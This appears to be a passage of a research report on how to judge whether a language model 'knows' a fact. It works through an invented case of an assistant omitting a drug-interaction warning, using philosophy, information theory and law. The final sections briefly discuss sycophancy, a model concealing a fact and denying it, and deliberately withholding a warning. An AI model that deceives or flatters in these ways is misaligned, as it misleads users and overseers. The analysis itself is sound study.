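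They also advise on how many rows to include. The conditions should be fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. A table with a separate row for every exact prompt would list behaviour without explaining it. In the medication case, it would be worth having separate rows for long and short lists of medicines, because cutting the list from six medicines to two raised the warnings from 4 to 38 in 100. Patients with different surnames presumably wouldn't need separate rows.

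Elga and Rayo wrote about people, but they deliberately left open what mechanism gives an agent its access. They suggest that the same table could describe customers of different alien species in a bar, even if the aliens' minds worked in entirely different ways. It is therefore reasonable to use the table for a language model, but the investigator can't learn from it why the drafting row is so low.

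### Information that a limited reader can use

Computer scientists reached a similar idea from information theory. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure how much information a reader with limited computing power can extract from the message.

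Let *X* be what the reader sees and *Y* what the reader has to predict. Let *V* be the set of prediction rules the reader is able to use. A rule *f* gives each possible value of *Y* a probability, and its cost is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Then

*H_V*(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average cost that any rule in *V* achieves when the reader sees *X*,

*H_V*(*Y* | ∅) = the lowest average cost when the reader sees nothing, and

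*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y* | ∅) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*).

The last quantity is the *usable information*. It equals Shannon's measure if *V* contains every possible rule. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore *X*.

Suppose a medicine list is equally likely to contain neither drug A nor drug B, only A, only B, or both, and only the combination is dangerous. A reader who hasn't seen the list can do no better than give danger a probability of 25%, for an average log loss of 0.81 bits. A reader who can check for both drugs always predicts correctly, so the list contains 0.81 bits of usable information for that reader. Another reader can look for only one item per list, and looks for drug A. If A is missing, the list is safe and the loss is zero. If A is present, the chance of danger is 50% and the loss is 1 bit. This reader's average loss is 0.5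 bits, so the list contains 0.31 bits of usable information for them.

Suppose a pharmacist puts a red dot on every list that contains both drugs. The one-item reader can look for the dot and get the full 0.81 bits. In Shannon's theory the dot adds no information, because anyone could work it out from the list, and processing a message cannot increase the information in it. Xu and colleagues argue that usable information should be able to increase, since computation can put information into a form that a limited reader can use. A model's thinking may do something similar. The investigator's direct question resembles the dot, because it picks out the right pair before the assistant starts.

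*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which compares the probability that the reader gives the true answer with and without the list. For a list with both drugs, the one-item reader's probability rises from 25% to 50%, a gain of 1 bit. The value is negative when seeing the list lowers the probability. For a list with only drug A, the probability of the true answer, "safe", falls from 75% to 50%, a loss of 0.58 bits.

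Probes fit this scheme too. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations may contain a lot of information but little that a simple reader can use, if they encode it in a complicated way. A simple probe is such a reader, so it can miss information that the activations contain.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes putting many comparisons on one scale, in bits, as a key strength of usable information. But a common unit doesn't determine which comparison matters. The same list holds 0.31 bits for one reader and 0.81 for another, so someone still has to choose the reader and what the reader should predict. That choice plays the same role as the weights in the average.

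### Cues that recover forgotten words

Psychologists measured the same kind of gap in people decades before language models existed. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested 929 high-school students around Toronto. The students heard a list of words in labelled groups, such as "bomb" and "cannon" under the label "weapons", and had to remember the words but not the labels. The nine kinds of list had 12, 24 or 48 words in groups of one, two or four. Immediately afterwards, the students wrote down the words they remembered, half of them on blank lines and half on answer sheets with the labels printed on them.

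The students with labels remembered more words from all nine kinds of list, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. It was largest for the list of 48 words in 48 groups, where the labels raised recall by 19.8 words (126%), from about 16 to about 35. Both halves had heard the same list in the same way, so they should have stored the same words on average. The students without labels must have stored many words they couldn't recall.

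Labels might also help students guess. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this with published data on which words people think of when they hear each label. For one of the lists with a small gap, students with labels wrote down 3.1 more words each. Guessing would have added only about 0.16 correct words, but the actual gain was 1.7. In the medication case, the control with the harmless antibiotic also checks for guessing.

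The labels helped students remember more of the groups, but not more words from each group they remembered. Once a student had remembered at least one word from a group, the average number of words recalled from that group was the same with or without labels, at 2.32 in the lists with groups of two or four. The assistant's profile is similar, because a reminder that names no drugs brings the rate of warnings close to the rate for a direct question, but the mechanism may be different.

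Human recall also varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list once and then tried to recall it three times in a row. Only about half the words came back on all three tests.

"Available" means something different in psychology than in this report. Tulving and Pearlstone call a word "available" if it is stored in memory and "accessible" if the person can retrieve it under the present conditions. Their "available" is closest to *encoded* as used here, and their "accessible" is closest to *available*. A psychologist would say that the interaction was available all along and that only its accessibility changed.

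### The objection that knowledge has no degrees

One could object that the profile measures how easily the assistant gets at something it either knows or doesn't know, and that knowledge itself has no degrees.

Ordinary English supports this view. People say that one day is hotter than another, but they don't say that someone "very knows" that Paris is in France, or that someone knows this fact more than the fact that Rome is in Italy. They do say that they know Paris better than Rome, but then they are comparing their familiarity with two cities, not how far they know a single fact.

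Elga and Rayo give a good example, though they use it for another purpose. They ask for an English word that ends in "mt". Most people have to think about it. When they hear the answer, "dreamt", they could fairly say they already knew it was a word and how to spell it. It would be odd to say they had known it slightly and now knew it fully. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about a chess player who overlooks that a move leads to an easy checkmate, and calls the player's problem "one of access, not ignorance".

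In 1996 David Lewis tentatively suggested a precise rule for this view, which Elga and Rayo quote. Under the rule, a person whose mind is divided into compartments knows something if and only if at least one compartment knows it. If each row of the assistant's profile counts as a compartment, the 90% on the direct question would be enough. The man's family would then be right to say the assistant knew about the interaction, whatever follows from that, and the 4% would reflect a failure to use what it knew.

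In another version of the objection, the profile measures reliability. Many philosophers think a person knows something only if they reached it in a reliable way. Reliability comes in degrees, but a person either meets this requirement or doesn't, just as a student with any exam mark either passes or fails. The figures in the profile would then be evidence about whether the assistant is reliable enough to meet the requirement.

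Both versions challenge only the claim that the measurements are measurements of knowledge. The access version gives a clear answer, but its rule is too generous. Suppose the culprit did have a beard. The witness who picks bearded men from line-ups could then count as knowing this, even while she confidently describes a beardless man to the sketch artist. Elga and Rayo reject the matching rule for belief, that an agent believes whatever any row of its access table contains. The rule also sets no threshold for when a row is good enough, even if we agree that 90% is enough and one lucky draft in a million isn't.

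The evidence from grammar is weaker than it looks, because a word can lack degrees and still have borderline cases. "Dead" doesn't go with "very" either, but doctors still disagree about whether some patients on life support are dead.

### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) sets out to explain borderline cases. On this account, believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel the way people expect of someone who believes it. A person who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house, and be surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Someone with all of them has the belief, and someone with none of them doesn't. If she has only some, the more she has and the more central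 they are, the more appropriate it is to say that she believes it.

The assistant seems to be an in-between case. It describes the danger when someone asks, yet usually puts the two drugs side by side. Schwitzgebel discusses a similar case in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, that of people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they weren't. He holds that it isn't quite right to say either that such people have the belief or that they lack it.

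This isn't the same as being unsure. The first witness has no doubts in front of the line-up or with the sketch artist. Similarly, a low drafting rate doesn't mean the assistant gives the interaction a low probability of being true.

Schwitzgebel also allows for excuses. If Joe doesn't offer a guest a beer because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb, that doesn't count against his believing that he has beer. Distraction by other mental demands is a weaker excuse, and tends to leave it unclear what he believes. Schwitzgebel offers no rule for telling good excuses from bad ones, but he identifies two considerations: how wide a range of situations the failure occurs in, and how much those situations matter. The developer could point out that the assistant fails mostly when it is arranging a timetable. The family could reply that arranging a timetable is one of the situations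 where the fact matters most. Both arguments are legitimate on Schwitzgebel's account, and the profile provides figures relevant to both.

The account doesn't fully answer the objection, because it concerns belief and the objection concerns knowledge. Philosophers have usually taken knowledge to require belief, and if it does, someone who half believes something is at best a borderline case of knowing it. But Schwitzgebel and Blake Myers-Schulz challenge that assumption in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2013). If they are right, the assistant could fully know about the interaction while being somewhere between believing and not believing it.

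Language models raise a further difficulty because Schwitzgebel's account gives a central role to dispositions to have conscious experiences. These include silently thinking that there is beer in the fridge and feeling surprised to find none. If the assistant has no experiences, it lacks those dispositions for every fact, and even a perfect behavioural profile would match only part of the pattern. An investigator can count only behaviour, as Elga and Rayo's tables in effect do, but that changes Schwitzgebel's account.

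Some philosophers identify a belief with a *representation*, something stored in the mind that causes behaviour, rather than with a set of dispositions. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) argues that this view can also explain the cases in between. A defender of stored representations might say that the assistant has the fact in its weights but fails to retrieve it while drafting. That explanation brings back the contrast between knowledge and access.

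### A concept made for language models

Another option is to use a new concept of knowledge instead of asking whether the human one fits. The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed one specifically for language models. A new concept can be defined to come in degrees, so the grammar of "know" no longer matters. But conclusions about knowledge in the ordinary sense don't automatically carry over. If a rule penalises those who knowingly cause harm, showing that an assistant had a high degree of knowledge in the new sense doesn't show that the rule applies.

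Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire *tacit knowledge* as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge in this sense if a single internal state explains a pattern of its behaviour. Two systems could then behave identically but differ in what they tacitly know, because one relies on a single state and the other on many separate associations.

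Disabling the part of the model that seems to store the interaction would add a test to the profile. Suppose the warnings then disappear both from direct answers and from drafts with a reminder. Both rows would then seem to depend on one stored item, and the differences between them would look like differences in access. If only the direct answers changed, the assistant might hold the fact in two places, much as models seem to need a second copy of a fact to use it in two-step questions. Asking how accessible "the" fact is would then be misleading. In either case, the investigator would still need controls to show that the damage hadn't simply made the model worse at pharmacology.

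The philosophers Fierro and colleagues surveyed disagreed about what knowledge is, so this dispute is unlikely to end soon. But the two sides differ less in practice than in theory, because both need a threshold before they can answer the family with a yes or a no. Elga and Rayo would ascribe a belief when the access table predicts "a sufficient portion" of the relevant dispositions, and Schwitzgebel leaves how close the match must be to context and judgement. Someone who thinks knowledge is all or nothing still has to decide how reliable the assistant must be, and under which conditions.

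## Thresholds for responsibility: what law and ethics count as knowing

Lawmakers and judges have already set knowledge thresholds for people, because the penalty for many harms depends on what the person responsible knew. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US state criminal law, has four grades of culpability. A person acts *purposely* if the harm is their conscious goal, and *knowingly* if they are aware of the relevant circumstances and practically certain of the result. They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* if they fail to notice such a risk when they should have.

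The Code covers human beings and, where relevant, companies and other associations. It does not mention software, so applying these grades to the assistant is only an analogy. The table pairs each grade that concerns knowledge with the nearest measurement. *Wilful blindness* means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects.

| Grade | What the person must have in mind | Nearest measurement | Where the comparison fails |
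|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Awareness of the fact | The rate of warnings when drafting (4%) | A rate describes many drafts, but awareness concerns one occasion |
| Awareness of a high probability | An estimate that the fact probably holds | The probability the assistant gives to "True" when asked whether the drugs interact | The assistant may never have considered the question while drafting |
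| Wilful blindness | A strong suspicion, plus deliberate steps to avoid finding out | None in the profile | A low rate can arise without any avoidance |
| Recklessness | Awareness of a risk that the person then disregards | Drafts whose thinking mentions the danger but whose timetable omits it | No measurement shows whether a risk was justifiable |
| "Should have known" | Nothing, if a reasonable person would have been aware | The rates with a direct question (90%) and a reminder (85%) | The standard is external, so it could apply even to a fact the model never learned |

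### Four probabilities that are easy to confuse

Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, people know that a fact exists if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. This probability is a person's own estimate that the fact holds, whereas retrieval probability is the chance that the model produces the fact. The Code's test therefore can't be used to classify the profile's 90% as high and its 4% as not.

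Suppose another assistant writes in all 100 drafts of the timetable, "There may be a one-in-five chance that drugs A and B interact." It always mentions the interaction but rates it as unlikely. The carer's assistant mentions it in only four drafts, but might put the chance that it is real at 95%. Multiplying 4% by 95% would not help, because the assistant never estimated anything at 3.8%.

Two further probabilities matter in court, and all the figures here are again invented.

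| Probability | Value in the medication case |
|---|---|
| That a draft mentions the interaction | 4% |
| That the interaction is real, in the assistant's own estimate | 95% |
| That a patient who takes both drugs bleeds severely | 1% |
| That the assistant was aware of the interaction, in the court's view | Depends on all the evidence |

The chance of bleeding determines how serious the risk was. *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (2011) explains that courts in homicide cases measure the risk to others objectively and treat the defendant's state of mind separately. At a 1% chance of bleeding, even a pharmacist fully aware of the interaction would not "know" that this patient would bleed, because the Code requires practical certainty about results. The family therefore has to specify what it thinks the assistant knew.

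The last probability concerns proof. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over automated trades, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) cited a rule for contract cases under which a court may find actual knowledge if it thinks someone was *probably* aware. In the earlier probe example, the assistant represented the interaction internally in an estimated 62.5% of the drafts that omitted the warning. If representing a fact counted as being aware of it, 62.5% would be enough for "probably" despite the 4%, though not for the much stricter standard of proof in criminal trials. But lawyers normally mean much more by awareness than a representation that plays no part in a decision.

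The Code's exception for a contrary belief suggests that the profile should count drafts that contradict the fact separately from drafts that omit it. Suppose 90 of the 96 drafts without a warning don't mention interactions, and the other six state that the medicines are safe together. All 96 count as failures to retrieve the fact, but only the six show signs of a contrary belief.

US states disagree on the threshold even for people. The Delaware Code (2025) contains the high-probability clause almost word for word. Missouri's legislature left it out, and in *State v. Nations* a Missouri court held that awareness of a high probability proved recklessness, not knowledge, according to Lexplug's summary. The court read the state's definition literally, as actual knowledge (opinion reprinted by Open Casebook). For a person's own conduct, North Dakota accepts a firm belief "unaccompanied by substantial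 doubt", according to a memorandum from the North Dakota Legislature.

### Wilful blindness

The Code's drafters wrote the high-probability clause to deal with wilful blindness, as Marcus explains in *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness*, but the clause does not require that a person tried to avoid learning the truth. The US Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011).

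Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, which it had bought in Hong Kong without US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him the design was a copy. SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew the sales it encouraged were infringing. A lower court had found it enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk, but the Supreme Court required more. A defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court still ruled against Pentalpha, because it could see no reason to keep the lawyer uninformed except to let Pentalpha deny knowledge later.

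Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think infringement is highly probable and still conclude that there is none. He also doubted that avoiding a fact is always as blameworthy as knowing it, and thought legislators should decide the question. But he did not demand certainty, and noted that the law often accepts judgements of probability as knowledge.

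Nothing in the assistant's profile shows deliberate avoidance. The closest evidence would be a note in its thinking such as "If I check for interactions I'll have to add a warning, so I'll skip it." Without evidence like that, 96 timetables with no warning show only that the assistant usually doesn't check.

The legal test fits the developer better. A developer would probably meet both requirements if its staff read a series of complaints about missing warnings, concluded that the assistant probably had a general problem, and canceled a planned evaluation so that no result would be on record. A developer that never thought of testing timetables would meet neither, though it might still be negligent.

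### Facts that a person holds but does not bring to mind

A person can know a fact and still fail to think of it when it matters. The psychologist Daniel Schacter describes parents who forget that their baby is in the back of a hot car. People are especially likely to forget a planned action when their attention is elsewhere and nothing reminds them of it at the right time. *Mnemonic agency?* notes that prosecutors have charged some of these parents with criminal negligence. Negligence seems the right category under the Code's definitions, because the parents should have been aware of the danger but apparently were not.

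Philosophers disagree about whether forgetting of this kind deserves blame. George Sher's book *Who Knew?* criticises what he calls the "searchlight view", that people are responsible only for what they are conscious of when they act. Three of his cases are meant to show that this excuses too much:

- Alessandra picks up her children from school and leaves her dog in the car on a hot day, as Jotwell recounts.
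- Julian runs a ferry onto rocks that are marked on the chart, because he is thinking about his girlfriend.
- Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics, and shoots her son, whom she takes for a burglar.

Sher holds that someone can be responsible for a wrong act without being aware that it is wrong. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the person must have had evidence that the act was wrong, must have fallen below an applicable standard by failing to recognise this, and must have failed because of their own attitudes, dispositions and traits. The standard covers what the person could recognise and needed to recognise to fulfil a duty. In one of Sher's examples, Joliet shoots someone in a panic. On his account, the shooting is attributable to her because her tendency to panic is part of who she is.

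On the opposing view, blame requires awareness at some point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes a common version, in which a person must be aware of both the action and its moral significance. Someone who lacks this awareness when acting can still be responsible if they had it earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unaware of the danger while driving, but may have been aware of it when deciding to drink. Alessandra would likewise be to blame only if she had knowingly taken a risk earlier, for example by ignoring the thought that she might forget the dog.

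Manuel Vargas objects that tracing fails in many cases where it seems to apply, because the person could not have known enough at the earlier time either. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that the problem is much smaller when one looks closely at what the person had to know. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, objects that the tracing view defines control too narrowly and so excuses too many people. He bases control on people's capacities instead.

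### What these views imply for 4 drafts in 100

On Sher's account, the assistant meets most of the conditions. The carer's message named both drugs, so the assistant had the evidence. It could also recognise the danger, since it did so in 85 of 100 drafts when given a short reminder. A timetable that doesn't mention a life-threatening interaction falls below any reasonable standard for such work.

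The low rate supports the claim that the failure came from the assistant's own dispositions. The assistant leaves out the warning in 96 of 100 drafts, so the omission is characteristic of how it drafts timetables. If it left out the warning in only 4, one could blame an unlucky sample. On Sher's account, a low rate while drafting combined with a high rate when reminded makes the omission more attributable to the assistant, although the low rate suggests that the fact was less available. But Sher's conditions apply to someone whose traits sustain conscious and rational activity. If the assistant has no conscious activity, it has no traits of the required kind.

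Tracing gives a different result. The carer's conversation included no earlier occasion when the assistant could have taken precautions against forgetting. The assistant's thinking might contain a relevant choice, such as a decision to skip all checks to save space. Otherwise, responsibility traces back to people, such as the managers who released the assistant without testing its timetables. Vargas's objection then becomes relevant, because if those managers had seen only the 90% success rate on direct questions, they would have had little warning that drafting was different.

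If responsibility depends on capacity, as Rudy proposes, then the effort needed to elicit the knowledge matters most. An assistant that needs a three-word reminder has the capacity to warn in a much stronger sense than one that needs fine-tuning, but someone still has to decide how much help an assistant can need and still count as having that capacity.

The reviewer of Sher's book points out that people ask about responsibility for different purposes. When we call Julian responsible, we might be deciding whether he should keep his licence or whether to remain his friend. These decisions may need different evidence of what he was aware of. In the medication case, the 4% is reason enough to stop using the assistant for timetables, whether or not anyone concludes that it knew.

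### Adding up what a company's employees know

A claim for damages would normally be against a company. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what an employee learns on the job, but each employee may have only part of the relevant information. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that managers could exploit this by dividing up the work so that no single employee knew enough to make the company liable.

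The best-known response is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a decision of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions. Each time he handed one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all.

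The bank objected that the jury could convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and that the sum of the compartments is what the company knows. But the prosecution also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, either through an employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was also evidence that individuals knew. One teller testified that a head teller had knowingly left a withdrawal unreported because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury acquitted both head tellers but convicted the bank.

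The instruction covers what *employees* know, and nothing in it suggests that a company knows whatever its software has stored. Suppose one of the developer's testers knows that timetables seldom contain warnings, and a pharmacist on its staff knows that many carers rely on the timetables. On the court's reasoning, the company knows both facts even if the two have never met. Adding up a model's knowledge in the same way would set a very low threshold. Everything encoded in the weights would count, however rarely the model combined it, and the assistant would know of the interaction even at a retrieval probability of 4%.

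Courts have invoked this doctrine only sporadically, according to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). It becomes harder to defend as a company grows, because a company with 50,000 employees collectively "knows" many things that nobody could have put together. Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* criticises corporate law for applying the same doctrine to every company, even though the significance of corporate knowledge varies with size and industry.

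There is a separate gap when one company develops the assistant and another, the *deployer*, offers it to the public. Suppose the developer knows that warnings are rare in timetables, and a home-care company that licenses the assistant knows that its carers ask for timetables every day. The instruction adds up the knowledge of only one company's employees, so on its wording neither company would know both facts. The developer could close this gap by giving the profile to its business customers, who would then be aware of the problem themselves.

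### Looking for the programmer's state of mind

*Quoine v B2C2* shows how judges dealt with a program that acted when no human was paying attention. The trading firm B2C2's program offered to sell the cryptocurrency ether at a "deep price" of about 10 bitcoin each if a trading platform ran short of orders. In April 2017, a failure in the platform's own systems caused such a shortage, and the program sold ether at this price, far above the market rate. Quoine, the platform's operator, argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew, or should have known, about it.

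Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Mr Boonen. It asked whether he had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The judges found that he had set the price mainly to protect his firm against unexpected events, so the argument failed.

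The Singapore Court of Appeal held that a programmer only needs to know of the *type* of mistake, answering commentators who had objected that he cannot foresee a mistake that has not yet happened. The court also extended the relevant period up to the moment of the contract. If a programmer learns of a problem after releasing the program and lets it keep running to exploit the problem, that knowledge counts.

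The majority limited this reasoning to *deterministic* programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge had suggested that the law might develop differently for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* applies this distinction, classifying systems trained by machine learning as non-deterministic because the same input may give different outputs.

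Whether the output varies probably doesn't matter. Under greedy decoding, the assistant would be deterministic in this sense, giving every carer with the same list the same timetable, but no programmer would have decided to leave out the warning. Boonen chose the deep price himself, so it made sense to ask why. The omission in the timetable came from training on an enormous body of text, and the developer's staff may never have thought about drugs A and B. The court's idea of knowing the type of mistake is easier to apply here, since the staff could have known that timetables often leave out serious interactions without knowing about this one.

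In dissent, Jonathan Mance asked what the people at B2C2 would have thought if they had known the circumstances when the trades took place. They recognised a major error as soon as they saw the trades the next morning, and he would have let Quoine cancel them. This resembles showing the assistant its finished timetable, which led it to identify the danger 95 times in 100. But Mance relied on the trades being easy to reverse and having harmed nobody in the meantime. His approach supports correcting a timetable that nobody has used yet, but is little help in assigning blame when a patient is already in hospital.

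### How measuring a profile can give the developer knowledge

Suppose the developer had measured the 4% rate itself a month before the carer made her request, and had left the product unchanged. The top of the sampling interval was 9.8%, so the developer would have had good evidence that at least nine in ten such timetables lacked the warning. Although a low retrieval probability makes it harder to argue that the assistant knew of the interaction, the developer's measurement of it is evidence that the developer knew the assistant usually omitted the warning.

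The developer would still not know that this particular man would bleed. But suppose carers request 5,000 timetables a month that include both drugs, and 1% of patients who receive no warning bleed severely. About 4,800 patients would receive no warning, and about 48 of them would bleed. The chance that none would is 0.99⁴⁸⁰⁰, which is practically zero, so the developer could be practically certain of harming someone without knowing whom. The Code's definition of "knowingly" does not make clear whether this is enough. Recklessness fits more easily, because the developer would have consciously disregarded a substantial risk, and would have had trouble justifying that when a short reminder could have removed most of the risk.

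For this kind of knowledge, some person has to know the fact. If an automated test writes the 4% figure to a file that nobody opens, the employees don't know it, individually or collectively. The family could still argue that the developer should have read the test results. A profile for other drugs might also be enough to show knowledge. If the developer had tested 50 dangerous pairs and found warnings in only 6% of timetables, it would know about this type of failure even if the pair A and B was not among those tested.

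This gives developers a reason not to measure availability. The wilful-blindness doctrine removes only part of that incentive, because it applies only to those who already suspect the answer. Negligence covers more, since a court can ask whether a careful developer would have run the test. In the Bank of New England case, the jury could also consider the bank's efforts to inform its employees and check their compliance, and its response to new information. A developer that measures a problem and promptly fixes it should therefore be in a better position than one that never looked, if courts credit the fix rather than treat the test result only as evidence of guilt.

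### Verdicts in the medication case

The table applies the thresholds to the assistant and to two versions of the developer. For the assistant, the fact in question is that drugs A and B interact. For the developer, it is that timetables usually omit serious interactions.

| Threshold | The assistant | Developer that never tested timetables | Developer that had measured the 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
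| Actual knowledge | Doubtful, since it rarely mentions the fact when drafting | No, unless staff learned of the problem another way | Yes |
| Awareness of a high probability | Unclear, since it may not have considered the question | Only if staff thought the problem likely | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | No sign of avoidance | Only if staff suspected the problem and avoided testing | Not needed |
| Recklessness | Only if its thinking mentions the danger | Only if staff noticed the risk and ignored it | Probably |
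| Should have known | Yes, by a pharmacist's standard | Probably, if careful developers test such uses | Yes |
| Sher's account | Only if it can have traits of the required kind | Possibly, if carelessness kept staff from noticing | Not needed, since staff were aware |
| Tracing to an earlier choice | No such choice is known | Only if staff could foresee the problem | Yes, the choice to leave the product unchanged |

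Most of the uncertainty about the developer concerns ordinary facts that a court could settle with emails, test records and testimony, while much of the uncertainty about the assistant is over whether a concept made for people applies to it at all.

### Is "did the model know?" the wrong question?

One response is to drop the question of knowledge and ask only whether the product was dangerous or whether the people behind it took enough care. In some areas, the law already doesn't require knowledge for liability. The Supreme Court noted in the deep-fryer case that someone who directly infringes a patent is liable even without knowing of it. The Code also exempts minor violations from its culpability requirements, along with offences under other statutes where the legislature plainly intended liability without fault.

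Under this approach, the family would not have to prove anything about activations, and the developer could not benefit from having avoided tests. The outcome also would not depend on whether a language model can have a state of mind. Penalizing the assistant for its own guilt would achieve little by itself, since the assistant has no money to pay the family and only the developer can change how the assistant drafts.

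Liability without fault would, however, treat a developer that ignored the 4% the same as one that could not have discovered it. That may be acceptable for compensation, since the patient's injuries are equally bad in both cases. It is harder to accept for punishment, and under the Code the seriousness of an offence can depend on whether the person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. This objection is a reason to ask what the developer knew, but not what the assistant knew.

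Even so, a court that doesn't ask whether the assistant knew may still need its profile, because the profile shows how the developer could have prevented the harm and how burdensome that would have been. The model's weights held the drug interaction, so a three-word reminder would have prevented most of the omissions. If the weights had not held it, the developer would have had to train the model further or connect it to a drug database.

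## Thresholds for telling misalignment from mistakes and for rating dangerous knowledge

A court can decide the family's claim by looking only at what the developer knew. But the developer's safety team has to repair the assistant, and the right repair depends on why the warning was missing. If the interaction never came up while the assistant was drafting, a built-in reminder may be enough. But the assistant may have learned in training that users like short, cheerful timetables, and so left out a danger it had represented. In that case, a reminder might fix timetables but leave the same habit in the assistant's other writing. Google DeepMind's plan separates misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew, so the team needs a threshold for what counts as knowing.

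### Four thresholds for one missing warning

The table applies four candidate thresholds to the timetable that the carer received, using the invented figures from earlier.

| Threshold | The assistant knew if | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Its weights hold the fact | 90 of 100 replies to a direct question describe the interaction | Knew |
| Probe | A probe can read the fact from the activations behind the timetable | An estimated 62.5% of drafts without a warning represent the interaction | Probably knew, unless a probe of the original timetable finds nothing |
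| Question | It would probably have stated the fact if someone had asked | 95 of 100 answers name the interaction when the investigator shows the timetable and asks about danger | Knew |
| Use | It stated the fact or acted on it in the timetable | No warning, and both drugs at eight o'clock | Did not know |

The probe and question thresholds can disagree in either direction. A question can itself prompt retrieval, so the assistant can pass the question threshold even if nothing about the interaction was active while it drafted. A model that had learned to conceal a fact could deny knowing it even though a probe can read it. The encoding and question thresholds also disagree for facts that the model rarely produces. If a right answer appears once in 160 samples and isn't luck, the fact is encoded, but the model probably wouldn't state it when asked.

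The use threshold seems closest to what people mean when they say someone knowingly did harm. Its weakness is that a deliberate omission leaves no trace in the text. An assistant that withheld the warning on purpose would have used the fact to decide what to leave out, but its timetable would look exactly like the carer's. The investigator has to run experiments on the model to detect that kind of use.

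### If encoding were enough

Under the encoding threshold, most factual errors by the strongest models would count as knowing errors. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro failed the standard for direct recall on 27.7% of the facts but had encoded 93% of those. GPT-5 failed on 38.5% and had encoded 88% of those. Even among the facts that the models could not recall with thinking, Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 87% and GPT-5 had encoded 75%. The test used prominent facts from an encyclopedia, not a sample of harmful errors, but results for a topic such as drug interactions would have to be very different to change the conclusion.

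The threshold would also penalise developers for improving their models. Gemma3-27B, a smaller model, had encoded only 63% of the facts it failed to recall directly, so more of its errors would count as mistakes rather than misalignment. If a developer taught its assistant more pharmacology, errors that had counted as mistakes could then count as misalignment, even if every timetable stayed the same.

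A threshold that flags nearly everything will also flag the dangerous cases, so an overseer who fears hidden motives might accept it. But the overseer would then need another method to tell those cases from ordinary forgetting, which is what the threshold was meant for.

### Stored facts and reasons for an output

Google DeepMind's definition doesn't require the encoding threshold, because it concerns the reasons why an output causes harm. The interaction's presence in the weights doesn't explain why the model left it out of a timetable. Shah and colleagues give one example of a system that rejects loan applications from minority groups because part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. That part of the model helps produce the harmful decision, unlike a stored fact that plays no part in drafting the timetable.

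The definition also doesn't require the model to have the harmful fact in mind. Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as a faulty reward, and flawed cognition that arises in other ways. They illustrate both with *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user, which may develop because human raters gave better marks to answers that matched their own views. If raters likewise gave better marks to short timetables, the missing warning would have an intrinsic reason, even if the assistant represented no danger while drafting.

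A literal reader can still stretch the definition to cover forgetting, because a failure to retrieve a fact happens inside the system, a probe might predict it, and no designer would endorse it. Shah and colleagues also hold that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a specific input, whereas assessing a mistake requires looking at the wider setting. This suggests that the carer's case could count as misalignment, since the message contained both drug names and an examiner could find the fault from the model and the message alone.

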